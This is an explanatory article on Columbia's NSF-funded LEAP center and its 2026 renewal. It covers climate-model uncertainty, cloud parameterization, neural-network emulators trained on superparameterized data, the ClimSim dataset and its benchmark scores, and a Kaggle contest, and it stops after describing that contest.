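# LEAP: Columbia's NSF-funded center for AI-powered Earth system modeling and its 2026 renewal

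## The renewed center and the climate-model problem it works on

Learning the Earth with Artificial Intelligence and Physics (LEAP) is a climate research center at Columbia University in New York. Its researchers combine machine learning, in which a computer program adjusts itself to fit examples, with the physics-based models that scientists use to project future climate. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the center with a $25 million grant that ran from October 2021 to September 2026, according to Columbia Climate School's *Center for Learning the Earth with Artificial Intelligence and Physics (LEAP)*. On 2 September 2026, the university's engineering school announced in *Five More Years* (2026) that NSF had renewed the funding for another five years.

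In those five years the center funded 26 research projects on the atmosphere, the ocean, the land, and the planet's ice and snow. Columbia Engineering highlights a handful of products, including LEAP Pangeo, an open cloud platform where researchers anywhere can work with Earth system data. Another is ClimSim, a dataset for training neural networks that will run alongside physical equations, which the school calls the largest of its kind. Some teams used generative AI, the technique behind image and video generators, to reconstruct the fine structure of tropical cyclones and simulate very rare extremes. The center also built a pipeline of AI agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code, then revise it based on the results. The agents translate parts of an Earth system model from Fortran, an old programming language, into JAX, a modern framework that makes it much faster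 to adjust the model to observations.

The school lists tools but does not report that they have made any projection of drought or heat narrower or more accurate. Its statement that ClimSim goes toward "further proving LEAP's core proposition", that AI and physical modeling can be fused, is too strong, because a dataset only provides examples to learn from. Any proof has to come from how a climate model behaves with the trained networks inside it.

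Over the next five years, the center plans to expand its use of generative AI to make models more reliable and useful, to use AI agents for scientific discovery, and to involve more of the public, officials and planners in its work. Pierre Gentine, the Columbia geophysicist who directs LEAP, also hopes to add wildfires and their smoke to the extremes it can help predict. The announcement gives no targets or dates for these plans.

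At the launch, the rest of the leadership included Galen McKinley of Columbia's Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory as deputy director, the computer scientist Carl Vondrick as director of data science, Laure Zanna of New York University as geoscience director, and the statistician Tian Zheng as head of education (Columbia Engineering, 2021). Ryan Abernathey, also at Lamont-Doherty, led the work on data and computing tools. Four universities joined as partners (New York University, Minnesota, Montreal and the University of California at Irvine), along with two institutes that build climate models, NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Their shared focus was the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which NCAR develops with NSF money and which LEAP set out to improve.

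### Why projections disagree

People who size storm drains or power grids need a number, and different climate models give them different numbers. Columbia Engineering describes current projections as too imprecise and too expensive to run, and writes that estimates of drought frequency and extreme rainfall "vary widely across models", without saying how widely. In Columbia News' 2021 article *Columbia to Launch $25 Million AI-based Climate Modeling Center*, Gentine gave the example that some models may predict 10 heat-wave days for New York in 2050 and others 20, and asked how you then adapt the grid to avoid blackouts. These figures are illustrative and don't come from two particular models, so they don't measure the actual spread.

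Columbia Engineering says that hundreds of billions of dollars a year in investment decisions worldwide depend on such projections. In the 2026 edition of its yearly estimate, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) puts the adaptation needs of developing countries at roughly $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). The previous edition put them at $310 billion based on modeled costs, or $365 billion when UNEP extrapolated from countries' own plans, according to Capacity4dev's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025). These estimates support Columbia Engineering's figure even without counting rich countries' needs.

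But UNEP's figures measure need, not actual spending. In 2024, developed countries sent developing ones between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion for adaptation (allAfrica, 2026). Even tripling international public finance would cover at most 29% of the need. A more precise projection helps a government choose what to spend adaptation money on, but the government must first have the money. In many of these countries, a shortage of money probably limits adaptation well before imprecise models do.

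Projections of the future climate differ for three reasons, and better models can address only the third. *Scenario uncertainty* arises because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit. *Natural variability* is change that occurs in the climate without any outside influence, such as the swing between El Niño and La Niña in the tropical Pacific. It makes one decade hotter or wetter than the next. *Model error* is the difference between how a model responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas and how the planet would respond.

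Researchers can separate the three by experiment. To measure natural variability, they run one model many times with the same emissions but slightly different starting weather, and look at the spread in the results. To estimate model error, they run many different models with the same emissions, average out each model's natural variability, and compare the results. This estimate is rough because errors the models share don't show up as differences between them. To measure the spread due to emissions, they run one model under several emission scenarios.

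For temperature over the next 10 to 40 years, model error is generally the largest of the three sources of uncertainty. Greenhouse gases build up slowly and the ocean takes decades to warm, so high-emission and low-emission paths lead to similar temperatures at first and diverge later in the century. Averaging over a decade and a large region reduces natural variability. According to Columbia News, global models all project continued warming for the next 40 years but differ on how much, and on how severe floods and droughts will be. Most of what planners build falls within that period, and LEAP has focused on it through what it calls near-term projections.

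The ranking does not hold for everything. Rainfall in a single city is so erratic that natural variability can remain the largest source of uncertainty for decades. Better models cannot remove this variability, so even a perfect one would give New York a range of outcomes. Natural variability could also explain some of the gap between 10 heat-wave days and 20.

### What falls between the grid points

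An Earth system model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice together. It divides the air into boxes roughly 100 km wide, stacked in tens of layers, and stores a single temperature, humidity and wind for each box, along with a few other numbers. It uses the laws of motion and the conservation of energy, air and water to calculate how fast each number is changing. It then adds the change over a short step, say half an hour, and repeats the calculation from the new values. A simulated century takes about 1.75 million such steps.

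With only one number per box, the model can't directly represent anything smaller than a box. A thunderstorm is a few kilometers across, and the eddies that mix the lowest layer of air can be smaller than a house. Modelers call these subgrid processes. They carry heat and moisture upward, make rain, and determine how much sunlight reaches the ground.

The obvious remedy is smaller boxes, but they require a prohibitive amount of computation. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples their number and makes the time steps about half as long, because air crosses each box in half the time, so the computation increases about eightfold. Going from 100 km to 1 km multiplies it by about a million. Forbes (2025), in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) lecture *Sub-grid heterogeneity of clouds*, argues that even at 1 km, models need some treatment of variation inside the box,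 citing satellite and aircraft data in which clouds smaller than 10 km supply 15% of the world's cloud cover.

So modelers estimate what they cannot simulate. A parameterization is a formula that takes the box averages as input and returns the combined effect of the small processes on those averages. Jakob and Miller (2003), in *Parameterization of Physical Processes / Clouds*, put the limitation exactly: the model can take in only the statistical effects of the small scales on the average state of the box, and the formula has to express those effects in terms of quantities at the scale of the box. In symbols, if *x* stands for all the box averages, the model computes

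rate of change of *x* = *R*(*x*) + *P*(*x*; *θ*)

where *R* is the part that comes from the known equations on the grid, *P* is the parameterization, and *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers in it. An atmosphere model has several such formulas, for radiation, cloud droplets, deep convection, turbulence and the exchange of heat with the surface, and they feed one another.

Suppose half the air in a box has a relative humidity of 80% and the other half 110%. Above 100%, excess vapor condenses into droplets, so the moist half should be cloudy. But the average humidity is 95%, so a formula that uses only the average and forms cloud only above 100% produces no cloud. Sunlight then passes unobstructed through a box that should be half overcast. *The parametrization of cloud cover* (Tompkins, 2005), another ECMWF lecture, explains that a box with uniform temperature and humidity is either all clear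 or all cloudy, and that partial cloud is possible only if conditions vary within it. Any formula that allows partial cloud therefore makes an assumption about that variation, explicitly or implicitly.

Many models have used a formula from 1989 that does make such an assumption:

cloud cover = 1 − √[(1 − RH) / (1 − RHcrit)]

Here RH is the average relative humidity of the box and RHcrit is the threshold at which the first cloud appears. Forbes gives 60 to 80% as typical for the threshold. RH counts only vapor, so it excludes the excess that condenses in the moist half. After condensation, that half is at 100% and the box averages 90% (ignoring the slight warming that condensation causes). The formula then gives 29% cloud cover with the threshold at 80%, and 50%, the correct value, with the threshold at 60%.

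*Parameter error* occurs when a formula could have produced the correct answer but one of its adjustable numbers had a poor value. Choosing these numbers so that the model's output matches observations is called calibration, or tuning, and is a large part of what modeling centers do.

A different box, with 90% humidity everywhere, should have no cloud. But it has the same average humidity as the half-cloudy box, so the formula also gives it 50% cover. Raising the threshold to 90% would clear both boxes. No threshold gets both right, because the formula lacks the information that distinguishes them. Tuning cannot repair this *structural error*, but it can hide it. A wrong threshold may offset the error enough to bring global average cloud cover into line with satellite observations, but the two errors may not keep cancelling in a warmer climate.

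Tompkins gave a real example of the same defect. A box at 80% humidity containing a thunderstorm has quite different cloud from one at the same humidity under the flat gray layer of a weather front, but a formula based on humidity alone gives the same result for both. That result is correct for the average of such boxes around the world but may be wrong for nearly every one of them.

Modelers have spent decades improving their formulas, with some success. Since 1995, ECMWF's weather model has tracked cloud cover from one time step to the next as its own variable, with separate sources and sinks, so cloud cover no longer depends on humidity alone. A more ambitious scheme that Forbes describes, known as CLUBB, tracks how vertical wind, temperature and moisture vary together inside the grid box. It handles both puffy and layered low clouds with one set of equations, but it adds seven equations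 to the model and needs time steps of a few seconds. Each gain in flexibility also adds parameters that someone has to set. Tompkins mentions a five-parameter curve that fitted aircraft measurements of moisture well, but says it was unclear how a climate model would determine the five values.

### Learning the formula from examples

An older scheme described in Tompkins resembles what LEAP does. In 1996 Xu and Randall ran a model with a grid fine enough to simulate clouds directly, and used its output to develop a formula for cloud cover based on humidity and the amount of cloud water. They chose the form of the formula by hand and fitted its three adjustable constants to the simulation. Tompkins cautioned that the formula could be no more reliable than the fine-grid model behind it, and that their cases, all convective, were unlikely to cover the full range of atmospheric conditions.

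A neural network uses the same idea without a hand-chosen shape. It is also a formula, but one built from a very large number of simple pieces. Each piece multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The outputs of one layer of pieces become the inputs of the next. With enough pieces, a network can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs, so the modeler no longer has to guess the form of *P* in advance. In a climate model, the inputs might be the temperature and humidity at every level above one point on the map, and the outputs might be the heating and moistening that the clouds there produce.

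Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The researchers collect many pairs of inputs and correct outputs, from observations or from a finer model. The computer runs a batch of inputs through the network and measures the error, usually as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. It then uses calculus to work out how a small increase in each weight would change the error. It moves each weight a small distance in the direction that shrinks the error, takes the next batch, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The researchers keep some pairs out of the training and use them at the end to check that the network has found a pattern and not merely memorized the answers.

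Columbia Engineering says current models can use only a small fraction of the available Earth system data. The cloud formula, for example, has only one threshold, so a modest number of satellite images is enough to settle its best value, and a million more would not change it. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can keep improving as more data come in. It can also take in the additional inputs needed to tell the two 90% boxes apart, so it might correct structural error, which tuning cannot do.

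Training reduces a network's error on the examples and, because the fitted relation is usually smooth, in the gaps between them, but nothing constrains the network beyond the range of the examples. Suppose a network learns cloud cover from boxes with humidities between 60 and 90%. It will probably do well at 75%, but at 99% it may return a cover of 130%, since no example ever penalized it for that. The 1989 formula is crude, but it cannot make this mistake because its designers built in exactly 100% cover at 100% humidity.

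Climate projection requires this kind of extrapolation. Air can hold about 7% more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, so in a world four degrees warmer the moistest air would hold around 30% more than it does today, and a network trained on present-day data has no examples of such air. Extremes are hard to predict even without warming, because forty years of satellite records contain few, if any, examples of a once-in-500-years flood. LEAP acknowledges in its description of its strategy that machine learning algorithms are good at imitating and interpolating but "have difficulties extrapolating or predicting extremes".

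The center's answer, as its name indicates, is to combine AI with physics. A hybrid model keeps the known equations for everything the grid can represent and uses the network only for the term *P*. The researchers also build physical rules into the network, for instance that it may not create water or energy. At the launch, McKinley promised algorithms that use physical knowledge "to robustly extrapolate to future conditions", according to Columbia Engineering. Such rules help because conservation of energy will still hold in 2060, and a network built to conserve energy has fewer ways to go wrong. But they exclude only physically impossible answers, and a network that conserves water can still put the rain in the wrong place. Researchers also can't check the network against measurements of a future climate. The nearest available test is a fine-grid simulation of a warmer world that they have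 kept out of the training data, but the simulation may itself be wrong, which was Tompkins's first reservation.

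## How the National Science Foundation awards and renews such a center

Training a network on cloud simulations and then testing it inside a climate model takes years and requires atmospheric scientists, computer scientists and model builders to work together. An ordinary research grant supports a few people for a few years. For larger projects, NSF has run the Science and Technology Centers (STC) program since 1987. Each center, including LEAP, is led by one university with partners elsewhere. LEAP competed under the rules in NSF's *Science and Technology Centers* (2019), a call for proposals also known as solicitation 19-567. NSF wanted projects too complex for its other grants, and it welcomed "sometimes risky approaches" to problems that had seemed intractable.

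### From a 12-page outline to an award

NSF ran the competition in stages, so most teams did not have to write a full proposal. Each team first had to submit a preliminary proposal by 25 June 2019, with a project description of at most 12 pages. The team had to state the problem it wanted to solve, what it expected to accomplish in five years and what obstacles it expected. It also had to explain what a center could do that NSF's other grants could not. A university could lead up to three preliminary proposals but win only one center.

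NSF planned to choose its finalists by late October 2019 and gave them until 27 January 2020 to write a full proposal of 25 pages plus budgets. The proposal had to cover more than research, because a center must also teach, transfer knowledge (get its results to companies, officials and others who can use them), and broaden participation, NSF's term for bringing in women, minorities and people with disabilities, who are underrepresented in science. The budget had to list the money for each of these activities separately, and any partner due to receive more than $100,000 a year needed its own budget.

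NSF did not allow Columbia to strengthen its bid by offering to pay part of the cost, a rule that keeps rich universities from openly outbidding poor ones. NSF wanted evidence that the university was committed to the project, but the description of laboratories, staff and other resources could not include financial figures.

The last step for LEAP was a site visit, which took place online on 22 and 23 September 2020. LEAP's *STC Site Visit* (2020) contains the schedule. The team presented its research in three parts, according to how much data was available for each problem: data-rich, moderate and data-poor. This division makes sense because researchers with little data have to rely more on physical equations, or on statistical models with few adjustable numbers. Separate talks covered the cloud computing platform and integrating the new components into an Earth system model.

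The research talks took 95 minutes in total, not counting questions, and those on education, participation, and work with companies and the public took 90. The list of attendees was similarly balanced, with climate scientists and well-known researchers in machine learning and statistics, such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Gelman of Columbia, alongside New York City's chief climate policy adviser, PepsiCo's director of sustainable agriculture, and five people from the bond investor PIMCO. One of the PIMCO attendees managed insurance-linked securities, investments that lose money when a disaster strikes, which would explain an interest in better storm projections.

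LEAP listed 22 partnerships. Five were for research (Google, Microsoft, the University of Montreal, NCAR and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, or GISS), five for education and participation, and 12 for knowledge transfer. Courtney Cogburn, a professor of social work at Columbia, was LEAP's chief equity officer and director of knowledge transfer.

The visitors were to deliver their criticisms and a list of questions at 7:15 on the first evening. The team had until 11 the next morning to prepare its answers and an hour to present them. NSF met privately with the leaders of the partner institutions before the presentation. The visitors had the afternoon to write their report.

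NSF had planned to announce its choices in early February 2021 and start the new centers on 1 June. LEAP's grant began in October, four months later than planned.

### Who the center could pay

NSF would not pay the salaries of scientists, engineers or educators who worked for federal agencies or for federally funded research and development centers, which are laboratories that the government pays for and an outside organization runs. This rule matters more for LEAP than for most centers because it applied to both of LEAP's partners that build climate models. GISS was part of NASA, and NCAR was one of these laboratories, so both had to fund their staff's salaries from other sources.

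The attendee list includes seven NCAR scientists as senior members of the project. One of them, David Lawrence, was the liaison for model development and gave the talk on fitting LEAP's components into an Earth system model. Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's GISS, was the liaison for that institute's model.

The rule covers only salaries, so LEAP could still, for example, hire a researcher at Columbia to work on CESM alongside NCAR's staff. But somebody who knows the model's code has to install a new cloud scheme, check that it doesn't disrupt the other components, and maintain it when the rest of the model changes. Most of the people who do this for CESM work at NCAR, and a renewed grant to Columbia does not pay them. If NCAR's own budget shrank, LEAP could meet every goal in its research plan without its networks being installed in CESM.

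### Annual reviews and the fourth-year decision

An STC award is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal funding in which the agency stays involved in the work after sending the money. NSF initially commits to five years and may continue the award for five more. Even during the first five years, each year's money depends on a satisfactory review and site visit, in which NSF looks at research, education, participation and knowledge transfer.

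The center must also set up an external advisory committee that meets every year. NSF approves the members, and nobody with a financial, institutional or collaborative tie to the center may serve. Machine learning for climate models is a small field in which many experts have written papers together, so the ban on collaborators probably excludes many of the people best able to judge the work.

A center may apply in its fourth year for funding for years six through ten. Outside experts review the proposal, visit the center, and write a report for NSF on whether the center is meeting its own goals and those of the program. If the center passes, its funding continues and it is still reviewed every year. If it fails, it gets one more year of reduced funding and then closes.

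LEAP's fourth year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so the case for renewal would have rested mainly on the center's first three or four years of work. Anything from 2026 came too late for the proposal, though perhaps not for the last stages of review.

The renewal is good evidence that LEAP is a productive center, but much weaker evidence that its central idea works. The reviewers came from outside and had a detailed proposal, and NSF could have closed the center. However, the reviewers can't have checked LEAP's projections against what happened, because the projections concern the next 10 to 40 years. They had to judge existing work, such as papers, datasets, software and tests of networks in models, along with teaching and outreach. A center with excellent papers and well-trained students could pass this review without having improved any projections.

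### LEAP's calendar to 2031

NSF will support an STC for at most ten years. LEAP's second award will therefore end in September 2031 at the latest.

LEAP can count on full funding for at most three of the renewal's five years, from October 2026 to September 2029, and each of those three depends on an annual review. The agreement includes a two-year phase-out in years nine and ten, from October 2029 to September 2031. NSF's rules do not fix how fast funding falls during a phase-out.

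Three years is short for some of LEAP's plans. To add wildfire smoke, as Gentine hopes to do, researchers would need training data and a network, which they would test on stored data and then inside a climate model, and they often have to return to earlier steps. The deadline affects doctoral students even sooner. NSF lets a center support a student for up to five years, and a doctorate in this field often takes that long. A student who starts in the fall of 2027 and needs five years will finish in 2032, after the center's funding ends. The group that started in the fall of 2026 is probably the last that LEAP can support through graduation.

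The team also cannot simply apply again. Under the 2019 rules, former members of an STC could enter a new competition only with a substantially different topic. NSF would return without review any proposal that merely extended an old center's methods to a slightly larger scope or a new region. Members may hold other NSF grants for their own research during and after the center's life, so individual projects can continue. Shared resources are harder to maintain through research grants because a cloud platform has monthly bills even when no one has a new project to propose. LEAP will need another owner or funder for its platform by 2031.

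### What the renewal is worth

Columbia Engineering gives no sum for the renewal, but the earlier award and NSF's newest centers provide some idea of the scale.

In LEAP's competition, a center could request up to $5 million a year. LEAP received the maximum, with a first award of $25 million over five years. Dividing that among the 26 research projects it has funded gives an upper limit of about $960,000 per project. The actual average must be well below that, because the grant also paid for teaching, outreach, administration and the computing platform.

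NSF announced $90 million over five years for the three new centers in the class of 2026, or about $6 million a year each. That is 20% more than LEAP got, but US consumer prices have risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so a new center can fund about as much research as LEAP could at the start.

We can't tell from either figure what LEAP will get. NSF sets the amount for each center according to its needs and plans and the funds available, and the phase-out will reduce the total. If NSF paid the old rate of $5 million a year for three years, then $4 million, then $2 million, the renewal would total $21 million, 16% less than the first grant. Inflation would also have made each of those dollars worth less than in 2021. A renewal below $25 million therefore wouldn't by itself mean that NSF had lost confidence in LEAP's work.

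### NSF's priorities in 2026

NSF now describes the program's aims differently than it did when LEAP applied. In announcing the 2026 class, NSF said the investments advance priorities in two recent White House memoranda on research, and Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of the NSF director, spoke of maintaining American leadership in science and technology. NSF singled out artificial intelligence, biotechnology, fusion energy and robotics.

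None of the three new centers studies climate. Northwestern University leads one on how DNA folding affects cell health, and the University of Texas at Austin leads another on how people and robots can adapt to each other. NSF renewed LEAP in the same year, and three centers are too few to show that it has turned away from climate research, since the choice also depends on who applied and how good the proposals were.

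The third center, TEMPEST, will use methods that closely resemble LEAP's. Led by Michigan State University, it will study turbulence, the chaotic motion of fluids and of plasmas (the electrically charged gases inside a fusion reactor). Its researchers face a problem much like the one in a climate model's grid boxes, because turbulent motions at very different scales interact and scientists cannot reliably predict the result. They plan to combine experiments, mathematics, large computers and AI to build models grounded in physics. NSF justifies the work by its value for fusion energy and national security, so an approach like LEAP's now has support on grounds other than climate. If researchers at the two centers share their work, LEAP may gain methods developed without its own funding. NSF brings the directors of its STCs together in a network for such exchanges.

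The other change concerns the participation of underrepresented groups. In 2019 NSF expected its centers to lead in involving them, and made this one of the four things it would review every year. LEAP designed its proposal accordingly, with a chief equity officer among its leaders and the National Society of Black Engineers and BlackSpace among its partners. The 2026 announcement emphasizes strengthening the technical workforce and giving students and young researchers hands-on experience, and does not mention underrepresented groups. The announcement does not set the rules for reviews, and LEAP's training programs could serve either purpose. But if NSF's reviewers now follow the newer emphasis, part of what helped LEAP win its first grant may count for less in the annual reviews that the rest of its funding depends on.

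## Training neural networks to stand in for clouds and convection

Three years before LEAP opened, its current director, Pierre Gentine, led a study that used the method behind the center's work on clouds. In *Could Machine Learning Break the Convection Parameterization Deadlock?*, Gentine, Pritchard and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to stand in for a climate model's formulas for turbulence, radiation and convection, the rising air that builds storm clouds.

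Each training example is a column of air above one grid box, and the correct answer is how fast the small-scale processes inside it warmed and moistened each layer. Satellites and weather balloons don't measure these rates directly, so the team took them from a more detailed model.

### From a cloud model to a formula

The researchers ran a small second model inside each of the 8,192 columns of a coarse-grid global model, an arrangement called superparameterization. The small model has eight columns in a row, each 4 km wide, which is fine enough to simulate a thunderstorm's updrafts instead of estimating their effect.

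Every half hour of simulated time, the coarse model passes the average conditions in its column to the small model, which simulates the clouds in steps of 20 seconds. The program then averages the result across the eight narrow columns, works out how much each layer warmed or dried, and adds those changes to the coarse model's state. To make training data, the researchers saved the small models' inputs and outputs. One simulated year produced about 140 million pairs.

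Superparameterization produces data already divided into coarse-grid and small-scale parts. A global model with 4 km boxes everywhere would also provide examples, but researchers would have to decide how to average its output onto a coarse grid and which motions count as small-scale.

The network takes the place of the parameterization *P*:

*ŷ* = *P*(*x*; *θ*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that describes the column, *θ* is the network's weights, and *ŷ* is its prediction of the true answer *y*. In the 2018 study, *x* had 124 entries: the temperature and humidity at 30 heights, the rates at which the large-scale winds were changing both, the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight, and the heat the surface gives off directly and through evaporation. The 120 entries of *y* were the warming and moistening by convection and turbulence, and the warming or cooling by sunlight and by infrared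 radiation, at each height. The network received no latitude or longitude, and the same weights were used for the whole planet.

In symbols, the average squared error that training reduces is

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*ŷ*ᵢⱼ − *y*ᵢⱼ)²

where *n* is the number of examples in a batch (1,024 in this case), *m* is the number of outputs, and *y*ᵢⱼ is the true value of output *j* in example *i*. The team first converted all the outputs to common energy units. Otherwise an output with large numbers would dominate the sum merely because of its units.

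To judge the trained network, researchers use a score called R², which they calculate for one output at a time on examples kept out of the training:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

The bar marks the average of the true values. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Worse networks score below 0, with no lower limit, which matters a lot for rain.

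Gentine and his co-authors trained their network on one simulated year and tested it on the next. It predicted radiation well at nearly all heights. It predicted convection best in the middle of the atmosphere, along the tropical rain belt and the storm tracks farther from the equator, where the heat released by condensation does most to drive the global winds. It did poorly in the lowest layer of air and in the stratosphere, where there is hardly any convection to predict. Its maps were also smoother than the simulation's. Training on three months of data worked almost as well as training on a full year.

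In 2018, Gentine told State of the Planet, Columbia's climate news site, that the approach "could be a real game-changer for climate prediction". The evidence was thin at that point because the team had tested the network only on stored data from an imaginary planet covered entirely by ocean.

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine then put a similar network inside the climate model and ran multi-year simulations. They added the north-south wind to the inputs and rainfall to the outputs. The network had nine layers and just over half a million weights, and it calculated the physics about 20 times faster than the embedded cloud models. It was also eight times faster than the model's ordinary formulas, but that comparison favors the network because the team made the ordinary version recalculate radiation at every step, which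 modelers normally do less often.

In the follow-up, Rasp and colleagues warmed the sea surface by 4°C, and the network trained only on the original climate produced unrealistic heating and large temperature errors. A network trained on half a year of data from each climate handled both climates and those in between. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) found much the same with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It reproduced the effects of warming only if its training data included a warm climate.

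### ClimSim

To build ClimSim, researchers repeated the 2018 procedure with continents, seasons and much more data. *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, along with software for testing networks inside a climate model. The main funding sources included LEAP's NSF award, the chip company NVIDIA and a US Department of Energy computing project.

The data come from the superparameterized version of the Department of Energy's Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). Each of its coarse columns has 60 levels, from the ground to a height of about 65 km, and contains a small model with 64 narrow columns in a row, each 2 km wide. The small model covers the lower 50 levels and advances in 10-second steps, while the coarse model advances in 20-minute steps. At each 20-minute step for ten simulated years, the team saved the state of each coarse column before and after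 the small-scale calculations. The warming rate is the difference between the two temperatures divided by 1,200 seconds, and the moistening rate is calculated the same way.

ClimSim has three versions. The high-resolution one divides the globe into 21,600 columns spaced about 1.5 degrees apart. With 72 time steps a day over 3,650 days, it contains 5.7 billion samples and takes up 41.2 terabytes. A low-resolution version with real continents has 384 columns and 100 million samples. The third, meant for quick experiments, also has 384 columns but simulates an ocean-covered planet without seasons. Producing all three took about 9,800 hours of computing on graphics processors.

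Users can choose between two lists of variables. The short list resembles that of the 2018 studies. Its 124 inputs are temperature and humidity at 60 levels, plus four surface or sunlight values. Its 128 outputs are warming and moistening at each level, plus rain, snow and six measures of the radiation reaching the ground. The full list has 617 inputs, including cloud water, cloud ice, winds, ozone, snow depth and how reflective the ground is. Its 368 outputs add the changes in cloud water, cloud ice and wind. A climate model needs the full list of outputs because it must update its clouds and winds and pass rain and sunlight to its land component.

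Yu and colleagues call ClimSim the largest and most physically comprehensive dataset for this purpose, and Columbia Engineering described it the same way in 2026. Nobody outside the project seems to have checked this claim. It is plausible, since ClimSim's 5.7 billion samples are about 40 times as many as the 2018 networks trained on, and the public datasets the team compares it with serve other purposes, such as weather forecasting or emulating radiation alone.

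But many of the samples are near duplicates, because a column of air changes little in 20 minutes. The team trained its own baseline networks on only every seventh time step. In 2018, three months of data were nearly enough to train a network, although the simulated planet had no seasons. More kinds of weather and climate would probably help a network more than further samples from the same ten years.

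ClimSim also comes from a different model than CESM, which LEAP set out to improve. Yu and colleagues expect networks trained on ClimSim to carry over easily because the two models have similar software, but a network that takes 60 particular levels as input will still need some adapting. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one encouraging precedent, in which another team trained a convection network on ClimSim and installed it in ICON, an unrelated climate model.

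### What the first networks scored

Yu and colleagues trained six baseline networks on the short list of variables at low resolution. They used seven years of data for training, the eighth year for choosing settings, and the last two for testing. They left a month's gap before the test years so that weather from the training period could not carry over.

The simplest was a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The team tried 8,257 variants of it and chose one with 1.75 million weights. A convolutional network had 13.2 million weights. It applies the same small set of weights at each height, so it works with patterns across neighboring levels. Another network compressed the whole column to five numbers and produced its prediction from those. The other three predicted a range of outcomes instead of a single value, and one of them combined 128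 networks.

The heavily tuned simple network had the smallest average error on nearly every output except warming and moistening, where the convolutional network was slightly better. The table gives R² for both, and for a fully connected network that used the full list of variables.

| Output (low resolution) | Convolutional, short list | Fully connected, short list | Fully connected, full list |
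|---|---|---|---|
| Warming rate, all levels | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Sunlight absorbed at the surface | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Infrared radiation reaching the surface | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Direct visible sunlight at the surface | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Rain | 0.08 | −38.69 | 0.83 |

Measured by R², predicting surface radiation is nearly solved, but predicting the warming rate, one of the main things a climate model needs from the network, is not. The team reported no R² for moistening or snow.

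The rain scores look far too low. The fully connected network with the short list had the lowest average error on rain of all six baselines but scored −38.69. Its average error was 34 watts per square meter, the unit the team used for everything. That is the heat released by condensing about 1.2 mm of rain a day, compared with a global average rainfall of a little under 3 mm a day. The score implies that the network is about 39 times worse than guessing the average, but an error of this size is only mediocre.

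The cause is almost certainly the team's method of computing R² separately at each location and then averaging over the globe. Where it hardly ever rains, the true values barely vary, so the denominator in R² is close to zero and even a trace of false drizzle makes the ratio very large. Suppose the true rain at a desert location typically varies by 0.01 mm a day and the network is typically off by 0.1 mm. The ratio of the squares is 100, so R² there is 1 − 100, or −99. If 99 other locations each score 0.8, the average over all 100 is still about −0.2.

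The team trained a second fully connected network in the same way for another comparison. Its average error on rain was within about 1% of the first network's, but it scored −1.5 instead of −38.7, which confirms how fragile the score is.

With the full list of variables, the average error on rain at low resolution fell by 30% and R² rose to 0.83. At high resolution, the average error on rain also fell by 30%, but R² for rain stayed at about −0.12 and R² for the warming rate fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that the extra variables improved the predictions uniformly at both resolutions. The team considers the high-resolution version, not the low-resolution one, relevant to real climate models, so the good rain score at low resolution doesn't yet show much.

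### Which outputs are hard to learn, and why

A low R² can mean that the network is bad or that R² is an unsuitable measure, as it is for rain in a desert or snow in the tropics. High in the atmosphere, where there is almost no water, the moistening rate stays near zero and R² measures little besides numerical noise. The team therefore left out the scores for moistening and snow.

It can also mean that the inputs don't determine the answer. Take two columns with identical average temperature and humidity at every level. One of them contains a mature storm left over from the previous step, and the other has only scattered young clouds. Over the next 20 minutes the first may rain at a rate of 10 mm a day and the second not at all. If the two cases are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 5 mm, which is wrong every time. Training with squared errors always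 leads to this kind of compromise, and it explains why the 2018 networks drew smoother maps than the cloud model. It also sets a ceiling on the score of any network that gives a single answer:

highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance of *y* among columns with the same *x*) / (total variance of *y*)

No architecture can raise that ceiling. In the example, all the variance is irreducible, so the best possible R² for such columns is zero. Rasp and colleagues suspected that much of the variability in the lowest layer of air, where their network was weakest, is chaotic in this sense.

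There are two ways around this, and the first is to add inputs. The small cloud model carries its storms over from one step to the next, but ClimSim leaves out their arrangement because it would take up too much space, so some of what looks like chance is missing information. A simple substitute is to give the network a record of what the clouds did over the previous two steps, since a column where it has just rained hard probably has a storm in it. Lin and colleagues gave six types of network this history, along with latitude and the changes due to large-scale winds, and the offline scores of all six improved.

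The other option is to have the network predict a range of outcomes and draw one at random, so that it gives 0 or 10 mm, as a real column would, and never 5. Three of the baselines could do this. Drawing at random lowers R², because a draw from the right distribution has a larger squared error than the average does. Networks therefore score better on R² when they leave out variability, including the heavy downpours that matter to people who build storm drains.

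### The Kaggle contest

In the summer of 2024 the ClimSim researchers opened the problem to the public on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, and offered $50,000 in prizes. Contestants had three months to predict the outputs from the inputs on stored data. Their score was R² averaged over all the output variables. About 700 teams made over 10,000 submissions. The teams came from six continents, according to Coupled Systems, the organizers' blog.

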